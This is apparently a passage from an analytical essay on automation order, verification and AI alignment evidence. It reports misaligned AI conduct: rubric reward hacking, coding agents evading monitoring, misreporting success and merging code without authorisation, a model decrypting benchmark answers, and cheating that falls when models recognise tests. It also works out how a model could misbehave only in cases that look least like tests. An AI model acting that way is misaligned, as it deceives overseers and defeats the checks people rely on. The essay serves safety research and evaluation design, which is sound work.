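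The last human tasks may also take a very long time to automate. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models automation that depends on accumulated data. When tasks are complements in this model, automation grows roughly with the logarithm of time, so about as much happens between years 10 and 100 as between years 1 and 10. People still do a "fat tail" of tasks throughout.

### High reward, low ability

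AT&T's telephone exchanges show how long people can keep doing a valuable bottleneck task before it is automated. Operators once made up over half of the company's workforce, so replacing them could save a lot of money. Mechanical switching dates from the 1880s, but AT&T began adopting it only in the late 1910s. Feigenbaum and Gross found that automating this function took nearly a century because nearly every other part of the business had grown up around the manual switchboard. AT&T first had to adapt the business and the technology to each other. Even then, automatic switching was profitable only in larger markets.

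AT&T had a machine that could connect calls, but machines still do the work badly in many of today's bottlenecks, which is why that work is scarce. The pressure to automate may therefore be strongest for the tasks machines are least able to do.

But a firm may automate a task even when AI does it poorly. The firm with ten times the code and unchanged review has an output of 0.91. If 5% of what its human reviewers approve is faulty, it delivers 0.86 units of good work and 0.05 of faulty work. If it switches to an AI reviewer that can handle ten times the volume, but 40% of what the AI approves is faulty (both error rates are invented), output rises to 5 units, of which 3 are good and 2 are faulty.

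The AI is a far worse reviewer, but the firm now delivers more than three times as much good work. Ignoring the cost of the reviewers, the firm makes more money with the AI unless each faulty unit costs it more than about 1.1 times what a good unit earns. A bank that bears the losses on its own bad loans might well keep its human reviewers. A software supplier might replace them if its customers bear the losses or the faults take years to appear.

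AI starts with tasks that it already does cheaply and well enough, so the premise that bottlenecks are automated first is wrong. The bottleneck then moves to the remaining tasks, and the reward for automating them grows until either the technology improves or the firm accepts worse work. A firm is least likely to accept worse work on high-stakes bottlenecks when it would soon pay for failures itself. The section "Do companies wait for checks before they deploy?" covers whether the cost of checking holds firms back more generally.

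This partly eases the worry about timing, because it leaves more time to develop checks for the hardest tasks. But it also makes the worry more specific. When AI makes production easy, the remaining task is very often checking the output, so oversight itself comes under pressure.

### Why the change can come suddenly

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, study a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks, where output depends on the quality of each task multiplied together. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better. Automating one task therefore changes the return to automating the rest, so the decision can't be made one task at a time. Workers' income can rise under partial automation because the bottleneck tasks they still do become more valuable. Firms may also have to automate several tasks together,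 even when the machines improve smoothly.

This bundling can make automation sudden. In an invented example, a product worth 10 depends on two steps, and people do each at a quality of 0.5, so the firm earns 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5. A machine can do either step at quality q, at an extra cost of 1.8 per step. Automating one step pays only if q is above 0.86, but automating both pays once q is above about 0.78. As q rises, the firm therefore automates nothing until about 0.78, then automates both steps at once. If one step is a check on the other, AI takes over the work and the check at the same time.

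*Workflows and Automation*, a Stanford working paper, describes a different mechanism with a similar effect. Doing one task can make a worker better at related tasks, as when programmers learn to review code by writing it. A firm may then keep people writing some code that AI could write, so automating the first few tasks in a cluster of related tasks adds little or nothing to output. Automating the rest adds more, because the firm no longer needs to keep its workers in practice.

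Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks are complements, the usual exposure scores overstate how many workers AI will displace. A job that is 75% exposed may keep all its workers if the other 25% is a bottleneck, then lose many of them quickly once AI can do that part too.

### Chains of AI steps

The check between two steps can disappear even if nobody sets out to automate it. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as a sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or AI can do it and a person checks the result. AI can also do several neighbouring steps in a row (a "chain"), with a person checking only the last one. If the check takes time t and the AI's success rates on the steps are q₁, q₂ and so on, the expected human time for a chain is t/(q₁ × q₂ × …), because the worker repeats the whole chain until it succeeds.

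One of their examples has three steps.

| Step | Time by hand | Time to prompt and check AI once | AI success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If the firm considers each step separately, steps 1 and 2 are cheaper by hand and step 3 is cheaper with AI, for a total cost of 25 + 6 + 4/0.9 = 35.4. Having the AI do all three in a chain costs 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6. The firm therefore gives the AI a step that it gets wrong 70% of the time, because about four attempts at the chain, with one short check each, cost less than doing the first two steps by hand. But Peyman Shahidi, one of the economists behind the model, says in Burnham's *How AI is reshaping workflows and redefining jobs* that a single step that is "super hard for the AI" can undermine the whole chain.

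The calculation assumes that the final check catches every failure, including those in steps that nobody looked at. If the reviewer instead misses one bad result in ten, about 1% of accepted results are faulty when AI does only step 3, but 22% are faulty when it does all three steps, because many more attempts go wrong before they reach the reviewer. With all three steps automated, the weaker check also lowers the cost per accepted result from 15.6 to about 12, since the reviewer sends less work back, so a firm that tracks only its costs would mistake the weaker check for an improvement.

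TD's mortgage agent works through a chain of steps that ends with the underwriter's memo. Checking the memo may not reveal that the agent misread a document three steps earlier.

Chains also grow in jumps, because small improvements in AI change little until a longer chain becomes the cheapest arrangement. The firm then reorganises several steps together. Demirer and colleagues prove, for a step and its immediate neighbours, that once AI does the step, greater reliability never leads the firm to give it back to a person. A firm that considers only cost would then have no reason to restore the old checks as AI improves.

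The order of the steps matters too. In another of their examples, a workflow has two steps that suit AI and two that do not. AI does both suitable steps if they are next to each other, but does nothing if the unsuitable steps separate them. A compulsory human sign-off between two AI steps would probably have a similar effect, so firms would gain more from removing it as AI becomes reliable at the steps on either side.

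To test the model, Demirer and colleagues combined Eloundou and colleagues' exposure ratings with Anthropic's records of AI use. They took the order of tasks from business processes documented by practitioners and from a language model's ordering of the tasks in each occupation. They found that AI does consecutive steps far more often than expected by chance, and that among similar steps, AI is more likely to do those whose neighbouring steps it also does. Both findings fit the model, but neither directly shows a firm dropping a check.

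### Automated review in software companies

The most direct evidence that firms automate checks comes from a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its technology chief told staff to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it joins the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 of the company's pull requests, submitted by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

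By April 2026 the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but it had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. It relieved the bottleneck mostly by automating review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that includes a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

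AI review overtook human review within months of the order. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while approving roughly twice as many without comment. Late in the period, the company began approving some changes automatically after an AI review, which automated the decision as well as the inspection.

In this case, each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review. Gans and Goldfarb's model might predict more careful review, since AI gave programmers time to concentrate on it, but that would be more likely if the amount of code had stayed the same.

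Review also differs from the weak links in the models because a firm can do less of it and still ship code that runs, whereas it can't finish a car without brakes. Review is therefore a bottleneck only while the firm requires it. The company still merged 85% of its pull requests, down from 91%, even though reviewers commented on a much smaller share.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. He and colleagues acknowledge that these measures miss many defects and any gradual damage to the code. Automatic approval had also not been running for long. The company was unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on it, so other firms may be moving more slowly.

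People still review most pull requests in open-source AI projects, but they leave fewer comments per line. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detectable use of AI, the same as in early 2024. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI, but that gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally. Human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their early-2024 level for pull requests with signs of AI and to 46% for the others. Reviewers may be paying less attention, though wordier or cleaner code would also attract fewer comments per line.

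Bodkin and colleagues looked separately at accounts that submit very large numbers of changes with automated tools. By mid-2026, people reviewed fewer than 30% of these accounts' pull requests, down from about half in early 2024. Part of that drop came from a changing mix of projects, since the rate was about 40% among projects active throughout.

Anthropic has the same bottleneck in a field with higher stakes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Human review is now the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In response, Anthropic has an automated Claude reviewer examine every proposed code change, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*.

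Approval may be changing at Anthropic as well. Bodkin and colleagues cite a scale of AI adoption by Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, who puts Anthropic at step 3, "pushing toward 4". At step 3, automatic reviews are among the main safeguards, and people step in only in exceptional cases. At step 4, Claude starts most of the agents, and hundreds or thousands run at once.

These companies automated the checking within months or a few years of automating the work, while AT&T's operators kept their jobs for decades after the invention of the automatic switch. One likely reason is that AT&T had to adapt its whole business to the new switches. An AI reviewer can read the same pull requests and comment in the same place as a human reviewer, so a software company has to change very little.

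## Does AI learn easily checked work first?

A firm can hand a task to AI only once AI can do it passably, so the order in which AI learns tasks limits the order in which firms automate them. Much of that learning now comes from reinforcement learning, which works best on tasks that someone can score. This is the best reason to expect AI to automate work in the order in which its alignment can be verified.

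In one common method, the model makes a group of attempts at the same task, say 16, and a grader scores each one. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat the attempts that scored above the group's average. Attempt i gets a weight of (Rᵢ − μ)/σ, where Rᵢ is its score and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. When four of the 16 pass a test, each pass has a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. When all 16 get the same score, the model learns nothing from them, because no attempt is above or below the average.

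### Verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei turned this into a general rule that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei adds that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei lists five conditions for a task to be verifiable, and the table applies them to two of Wei's examples: finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 unit hexagons, and judging a new diet of only bison and broccoli.

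| Condition | Packing hexagons | Judging the diet |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes, a smaller outer hexagon is better | Partly, since people value weight, energy and long life differently |
| A check takes seconds | Yes | No, it takes years |
| Many solutions can be checked at once | Yes, by computer | Only with a separate group of volunteers for each diet |
| The score closely tracks quality | Yes, it is a measurement | No, people stray from diets and differ in other habits |
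| Solutions can be ranked by degree | Yes, by side length | Partly, by average health, once the results are in |

Wei rates the hexagon problem as meeting all five conditions. Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that proposes solutions, scores them and improves on the best, works on problems of this type. Wei says only that testing the diet would take years. The other entries for the diet follow from how dietary trials work.

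The main evidence for the law is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks that researchers have proposed, and most of those are easy to verify. But Wei observes that a benchmark that is hard to verify would be unlikely to become popular. Researchers have therefore measured AI much less on hard-to-check work, and its performance there could be better or worse than the law implies. The law is also hard to refute, because when AI fails at an easily checked task, the law's defenders can always say the task was not solvable.

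People can make a task easier to verify by preparing the check in advance. Reading code for errors is tedious, but a good set of tests can check it in seconds, and an answer key makes checking a competition problem just as quick. A company that wants to train AI on a task can pay experts to write the tests or answer key, so AI can learn that task earlier than it otherwise would.

### Is checking easier than doing?

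Verifier's law depends on the older idea that checking work is usually easier than doing it. A sudoku, for example, takes much longer to solve than to check. Wei's exceptions include the sum of two 900-digit numbers, which takes as much work to check as to find, and essays, which can take longer to fact-check than to write.

Critics also cite cases where the gap is far larger. Anyone with a computer can multiply two large primes, but someone who sees only the product may be unable to tell that it has exactly two prime factors. Writing a program that eventually stops is easy, but no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it stops.

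Defenders reply that a person who delegates work doesn't have to judge every possible program, because they can ask for one that comes with a proof that it stops and send back anything they can't follow. This is a good answer when the worker has no reason to mislead them, but it is weaker when the worker may be hiding something, because the worker could write a flawed proof that looks easy to follow.

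The argument is clearest for computer security. If an AI reviewer reports a hole in some code, a programmer can usually confirm it by breaking in. No single demonstration can confirm a report that the code has no holes, because that report covers every possible input. Fixing each hole the reviewer finds doesn't show whether any are left. The same problem affects Wei's claim that any layperson can quickly verify that a website like Instagram works. A layperson can quickly check that pages load and photos post, but not whether the site leaks passwords.

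Saying that an AI system is aligned is also a claim about how it behaves in every situation. A second AI system that helps people find flaws in the first therefore makes it easier to prove misbehaviour, but not much easier to prove good behaviour.

### Proofs that need no trust

Mathematicians can check a claim that covers infinitely many cases by proving it. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in such detail that a small program, the kernel, can check every step. Nobody then has to trust the person who wrote the proof, or even understand the proof.

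On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, made with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge published Lean code but no paper. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

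A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified all 17 million lines. Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics. The communities confirmed that the formal statement matches the hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independently written checkers accept the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that one of these checkers accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes.

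Torres reports that a human-written 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis also appeared on 20 November. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. Finding an error in a prose proof can be as quick as running Lean, but if those readers had found nothing, nobody could have certified all 940 pages by the next day.

Mathematicians are starting to wait for this kind of check. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), a mathematician named Buckmaster held back a result because Lean had not yet verified it.

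People still have to judge whether the formal statement is the right one. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that an author can redefine even the natural numbers in Lean, so a file may seem to prove Fermat's Last Theorem but prove something else. Mathlib's maintainers had already vetted the formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis.

The checkers can have bugs too. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that some people wondered whether an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless asked to, but there was a short spike in newly found bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Lean's developers encouraged people to write more checkers. There are now 36, and Breitner built one with a formal proof of its correctness.

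Mathematics has a negative verification lag because Lean, which dates from 2013, could check proofs like these years before AI could produce them. Volunteers had also done much of the preparation. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), every result added to the library makes later proofs faster to write. This approach would work in few other fields, because nobody can state goals such as "a sound credit policy" in Lean.

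AI's success in mathematics fits verifier's law but doesn't show that checkability caused it. It may also have helped that mathematics needs no laboratory and that centuries of it are available as text. The amount of human help also varied. Torres cites a report in Quanta Magazine that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work, while most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt.

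### Ranking jobs by what AI can learn

A more general test needs a ranking of all work by how easily AI could learn it. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) built one, the Reinforcement Learning Feasibility Index. They assessed how feasible it would be to set up reinforcement learning for each of 17,951 O*NET tasks, using methods that exist now or plausibly could exist within five years.

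An AI model rated the tasks, first deciding whether each one needs a physical body. It gave those that do a score of zero, because the index covers only training that happens in software. In the revised version of the index, 43.9% of tasks score zero for this reason. The model then rated each remaining task from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions, writing a justification before each number. The averages below are from the first version, published in May 2026.

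| Dimension | What a 10 means | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | A program can check the result with certainty | 4.5 |
| Simulation | The setting is already digital and cheap to copy | 5.4 |
| Observability | All the relevant information is in digital form | 5.5 |
| Variability | Every instance has the same structure | 3.7 |
| Decision depth | One input leads to one output | 4.4 |
| Feedback | Signals arrive at once, for every step | 4.6 |
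| Tool access | Software can do the task through code or text | 6.1 |
| Tangible output | The result can be graded on its own | 6.4 |

A task's score is 100 × (S − 1)/9, where S is the average of its eight ratings. A job's score is the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by each task's importance. In the first version, data entry keyers scored highest, at 71.0, and credit authorisers, checkers and clerks were fourth, at 66.6. Office and administrative jobs averaged 49.2, computing and mathematical jobs 47.1, business and financial jobs 42.0 and construction jobs 8.2.

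This order resembles the order of actual use, though chief executives are an exception. They score low on the index because their decisions are hard to simulate or grade, yet most of them use generative AI at work. People can evidently get help from AI with work that AI would have trouble learning to do alone.

Verification is only one of the eight dimensions, so a task rated 1 for verification and 10 for everything else would score 87.5, higher than any job in the first version. The ratings tend to rise and fall together, though, with a single common factor explaining 65% of their variation, so high-scoring tasks are usually easier to check. But the rubric also gives credit for AI graders, so a good verification rating doesn't guarantee that a task has an output check.

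Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink developed the rubric with reinforcement learning experts and compared it with confirmed cases of deployment. In job advertisements up to November 2025, they found that openings fell by 2.9% more after ChatGPT's release for each standard deviation increase in a job's score, though this result is only marginally significant (p = 0.085). The first version of their paper does not validate the rubric against human experts' ratings or measured adoption, which they left to future work.

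A bigger concern is how much the results depend on the AI rater. The first version used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the revised version uses Gemini 3.8 Flash, with GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 for comparison. The indices from all three newer models correlate at 0.91 to 0.92 with β, the middle version of the exposure score by Eloundou and colleagues. Most of this agreement is about which work requires a physical body. Among the tasks that pass the gate, the correlations fall to between 0.38 and 0.43. Those figures use GPT-4's exposure ratings. With human ratings of the same measure, the correlation for Gemini 3.8 Flash is −0.10.

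Exposure and learnability are different, so a low correlation between them doesn't make the index wrong. But AI raters agree with each other more than with people here, and some of that agreement may come from a shared bias. In the first version, higher-paid jobs were easier for AI to learn after allowing for seniority, but in the revision pay made no significant difference. This change matters for the rival explanation, that AI automates expensive labour first. If learnable jobs were also the well-paid ones, both explanations would predict much the same order.

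### Learnable and dangerous

The index differs most usefully from exposure scores for monitoring and control jobs. Power plant operators and railroad conductors have low exposure scores because working with text raises those scores and these jobs involve little of it. They score higher on the index because instruments continuously report the state of the system, the operator chooses from a limited set of actions, and the result of each choice soon shows up in the readings. Software can also simulate much of the work. The revised version puts nuclear reactor operators in this group.

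The group is small, with 48 of 888 occupations and 3.3% of job records, and its membership depends on which tasks are counted. When Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink repeat the comparison without the physical tasks, the group grows to 150 occupations, only 17 of which were in it before. Learnability also doesn't predict whether AI will be used, because use depends on wages, costs and law.

Even so, these jobs count against the hope that easily learned work will mostly be low-stakes. A simulator can score an operator thousands of times a day on keeping a turbine within its limits, but it can score the response to an accident only if somebody thought to simulate that accident. An output check is easy for the routine part of the job, but because the stakes are high, the job needs a rare-failure bound, which takes far longer to establish ("How far have checks come in vehicles, power plants and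 weapons?" covers the evidence).

### Rewards without a right answer

Developers now have a substitute for right answers in training, which weakens the protection verifier's law would otherwise give a lot of professional work. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had one language model write a checklist of 7 to 20 criteria for each question in medicine and science, and a second model grade answers against it. In one version, essential criteria have a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and avoiding a pitfall 0.9. The reward is the weighted share of criteria the answer meets.

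Suppose the rubric for a question about chest pain has one criterion of each type. An answer earns (1 + 0.3 + 0.9)/2.9, or 76%, if it sends the patient to hospital, explains why and avoids a dangerous drug, but leaves out the important list of warning signs. A right-or-wrong test is a rubric with one criterion.

The best version gave the grader the checklist and had it give one overall mark. On HealthBench, a test built from 5,000 medical conversations and criteria written by doctors, models trained this way scored up to 31% higher than those trained with a grader that had no checklist. Expert knowledge still helped. Training with checklists written using a reference answer led to a score of 35.9% on part of the test, against 32.0% for checklists written without one. But Gunjal and colleagues used the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, as the grader in both training and testing, so some of the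 gain could have come from learning what that grader scores highly.

The method has spread since then. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes systems that use material from the web to write a checklist for each open-ended question. Others use rubrics in mathematics to penalise bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

Later experiments with GPT-4o-mini as the grader found the same problem. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical checklists. Every 20 steps, they tested it on HealthBench questions and had both the training grader and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, mark the answers. Both scores rose at first. The score from the stronger grader peaked at 31.2% at about step 240 and then began to fall, while the score from the training grader kept climbing to 72%. By step 600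 the two were 44 points apart. On science questions, the score from the stronger grader fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

A grader that was merely generous would have given higher marks throughout, without making the two scores move in opposite directions. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the grader's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. The noise averages out over thousands of attempts, but bias, such as favoring long or flattering answers, remains, and training can raise the score by producing more of what the bias rewards.

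In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the share of criteria newly credited by the grader that a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected. In medicine, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training. Typically the grader accepted half of a two-part requirement, assumed something the answer never stated, or gave credit for merely addressing the right general topic. A stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, made about a seventh as many such errors, and the share of its newly credited criteria that the panel rejected stayed between 15% and 21%.

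Better grading didn't solve the problem, because the checklists were incomplete. After training with the stronger grader, three judge models using the checklist preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical questions. Without the checklist, the same three models preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the checklists' weight went to things an answer should contain and under 9% to things it should avoid. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that it is easier to list good content than the ways an answer can mislead.

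Both experiments used fairly small models, and the reference judges were AI models too, though the panel agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other. There are partial remedies. Yang and colleagues ignored a random 30–50% of the criteria at each step so that no single shortcut worked every time. With this change, the model finished at about 53% on science questions instead of 46%, still well below its peak. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the checklists before training begins.

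These results weaken the link between how easily work can be checked and how easily AI learns it. In both experiments on medical questions, the model really improved for a while, so AI can learn work that has no right answer. Training requires only a score that is easy to produce and roughly right, and almost any written work can be scored this way.

### Good enough to train on

"Verifiable" can mean that a check is good enough for training or that it is good enough to rely on in use, and the second standard is much harder to meet. Training compares attempts with each other by subtracting the group's average score from each one, so a grader that gives every answer 20 points too many works as well as an accurate one. But a hospital that used the same grader to decide whether the system was ready would overrate it by 20 points.

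Suppose a grader passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones (all numbers here are invented). Its scores are useful for training because good answers score three times as high on average. But if the system is right 80% of the time, about 8% of the answers that pass are wrong. Now suppose further training makes wrong answers more persuasive, so that 80% of them pass, without changing how often the system is right. The overall pass rate rises from 78% to 88%, which looks like progress, but the share of passing answers that are wrong rises to 18%.

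A task can also have an answer key during training but none when the model is used. Developers can train a model on old medical cases because they know how each one turned out, but a doctor who uses the model on a new patient may wait months to learn whether its advice was right.

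## How well can anyone verify that a system is aligned?

A rough score is enough to train a system, but a hospital or bank that relies on the system needs to know how it will behave. The evidence for this comes from the same few general methods in every field. The table rates each method by the highest of the four levels of verification it can reach on its own today.

| Method | Highest level today | Main obstacle to the next level |
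|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Reliability measurement, for the format tested | Real work differs from the test |
| Field trials and monitoring | Rare-failure bound, if cases are plentiful and failures visible | Good behaviour so far may not carry over to new conditions |
| Human review | Output checks, and reliability measurement from samples | People can read only a small share of the work |
| AI-assisted oversight, such as debate | Output checks on some tasks | Weaker overseers often lose to stronger systems |
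| Behavioural audits before release | Comparisons of reliability between models | Models often recognise tests |
| Interpretability | Early clues towards alignment evidence | The readings have no established error rate |

None of these methods yet provides alignment evidence strong enough to rely on. Such evidence would have to cover how a system behaves in new conditions or when nobody is watching, which is where each method is weakest.

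### How many trials a safety claim needs

The simplest evidence of safety is a long record without a failure. By the rule from the lending example, n independent trials without a failure put a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate, so showing that failures are rarer than one in a million takes about three million trials. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the number of trials needed rises to about 4.7 million.

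A popular chatbot quickly accumulates three million conversations, but that record supports a failure-rate bound of one in a million only if someone would have noticed any failure. If users and monitors notice one failure in ten, the bound weakens to one in 100,000. The trials also have to be independent, but copies of a model tend to make the same mistake in the same situation.

The count of cases starts again with each new version. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, its report on the model's safety tests, is dated 1 September. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives 9 November as the launch date of the next version. To establish a bound of one in a million on the failure rate in those ten weeks, a user of Fable 5.1 would have needed about 43,000 independent cases a day. A large software company might manage that, but a hospital deciding on rare cancers could not.

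### The evaluation gap

Benchmarks are much quicker than field records, but they measure something different. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and in the real world. The gap affects measurements of both what models can do and how they tend to behave. People use one model in so many ways that testers can't anticipate every failure. In one medical study the report cites, models with strong benchmark scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions.

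*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points depending on the format of the test, and that a result in one format doesn't predict the size of the difference. A developer who tests a model only with multiple-choice questions may therefore learn little about how safely it works as an agent.

A capable model can also defeat a benchmark. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases where the model recognised the test and decrypted the benchmark's answers. Those correct answers show that the model is capable at a different task from the one the benchmark was supposed to measure.

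Monitoring real use avoids some of these problems. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents. It found severe cases of evading monitoring and of misrepresenting success, each in about 2% of sessions. Some agents merged code without authorisation or falsely claimed that a review agent had approved it. A random sample of that size would estimate a 2% rate to within about 0.3 percentage points, so this is a usable measurement of reliability, although the result also depends on what counts as severe.

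Anthropic reports a far lower rate from monitoring traffic inside the company, where Fable 5.1 worked around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because a session can contain many completions and the models and definitions also differ. Still, a buyer who saw only one of the rates would get a very different impression depending on which one it was.

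### Tests that the system can recognise

The 3/n rule assumes that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use. But a system might misbehave only when it takes a case to be real. If it misbehaves at rate p in those cases and recognises a share d of tests, its failure rate in testing is p(1 − d), and n clean tests show only that p is below 3/(n(1 − d)). If it recognises 90% of tests, showing that p is below one in a million takes 30 million clean tests instead of three million, and if it recognises every test, no number is enough.

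The system may also mistake real work for a test and behave well for that reason. If this happens in a share f of real cases, failures are (1 − f)/(1 − d) times as common in use as in testing. A system that always suspected a test would always behave well, at least until it learned to tell tests from real work.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real conversations. In *EvalDetectBench*, they showed 12 models transcripts from a collection of 413 tests and 333 real conversations. They asked each model up to five questions about where a transcript came from, using the questions that worked best for that model. Their main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. A model that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

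The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models tested each scored highest among their company's models, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest overall. All 12 are older than today's leading models, which can probably do better.

A model that tells tests from real work with an AUROC of 0.89 makes many mistakes, but it could still exploit this ability by being cautious. Suppose it scores how much each case looks like a test, and the scores for tests and real work follow two bell curves of equal width. If the model considers misbehaving only in the 10% of real cases that look least like tests, about 0.13% of tests fall below the same threshold. Failures are then about 78 times as common in real use as in testing, so three million clean tests would cap the real failure rate at about one in 13,000 instead of one in a million.

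No experiment shows a model following such a rule. Li and colleagues measured what models can recognise when asked, which they treat as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted. That limit holds only if the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. The scores also depended partly on which model had written the real conversations, which accounted for 11% of the variation. In one comparison, about half of the models' answers labelled real coding sessions as tests.

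Some evidence shows that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a pseudonymous researcher put Claude models in a coding environment where they could cheat by taking a shortcut. Fable 5.2 did so in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt opened with a line identifying the environment as a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate slightly, from 57% to 53%. If the result holds more widely, a test that Fable 5.2 recognises could understate its cheating almost fivefold. However, peralice spent only a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative, and the line was blunter than anything a model would usually see.

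Earlier experiments altered a model's internal activity as it ran to change its awareness of being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) recounts that when Anthropic did this to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 less likely to say that it was in a test, the model took more misaligned actions in some cases. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which the size and direction of the effects differed between models. A model may even behave worse in a test because it has worked out that nothing in the simulation is real. Test results can therefore make a model look better or worse aligned than it is, and a developer who doesn't know which can't simply correct for the error.

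Measurements of evaluation awareness have improved faster than measurements of its effect. For the November system card on Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used an AI investigator with access to the model's internal activity. The investigator found signs in 43% of audit transcripts that the model privately treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. The figure was 32% for Claude Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes behaviour. The objection is fair, because the 43% figure is hard to use without that estimate. It would be harmless if awareness barely changed how well the model behaved, but a fivefold effect would make many of the audit's scores unreliable.

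### What the newest audits test

Developers count failures in ordinary use and also test models in situations designed to provoke failures. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 (the same model as Fable 5.1, but with looser safeguards) combined an automated audit with a review of training records, monitoring of the company's own use, reports from outside testers and an analysis of the model's internals.

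In the audit, an investigator model probes the target model in a simulated scenario. The investigator can write the target's instructions, play the user, make up tool results, and rewind the conversation to try a different approach. A separate judge model scores the transcript on several dozen dimensions, such as deceiving users and bypassing human approval. Anthropic runs about 4,100 sessions from about 2,100 scenarios for each target model.

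Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse overall than Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5. The scores depend heavily on which scenarios Anthropic chose, so the company considers them useful mainly for comparing models. A bank that reads the card can learn that one model misbehaves less than another, but not how often either would misbehave in the bank's own work.

If the 4,100 sessions were independent samples of real use and none contained a severe failure, they would put an upper bound of about one in 1,400 on the failure rate. An audit of that size would have about a two-in-three chance of missing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 cases. The scenarios are much more provocative than ordinary work, so the real audit should catch more than this, but how much more is unknown.

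Anthropic acknowledges that some behaviours are too rare for any feasible number of investigations to characterise well, which it calls "an inherent limitation of behavioral evaluations". It also lists gaps it hopes to close, including very long tasks, work by several agents together, languages other than English, and tasks that can't be completed without breaking the rules.

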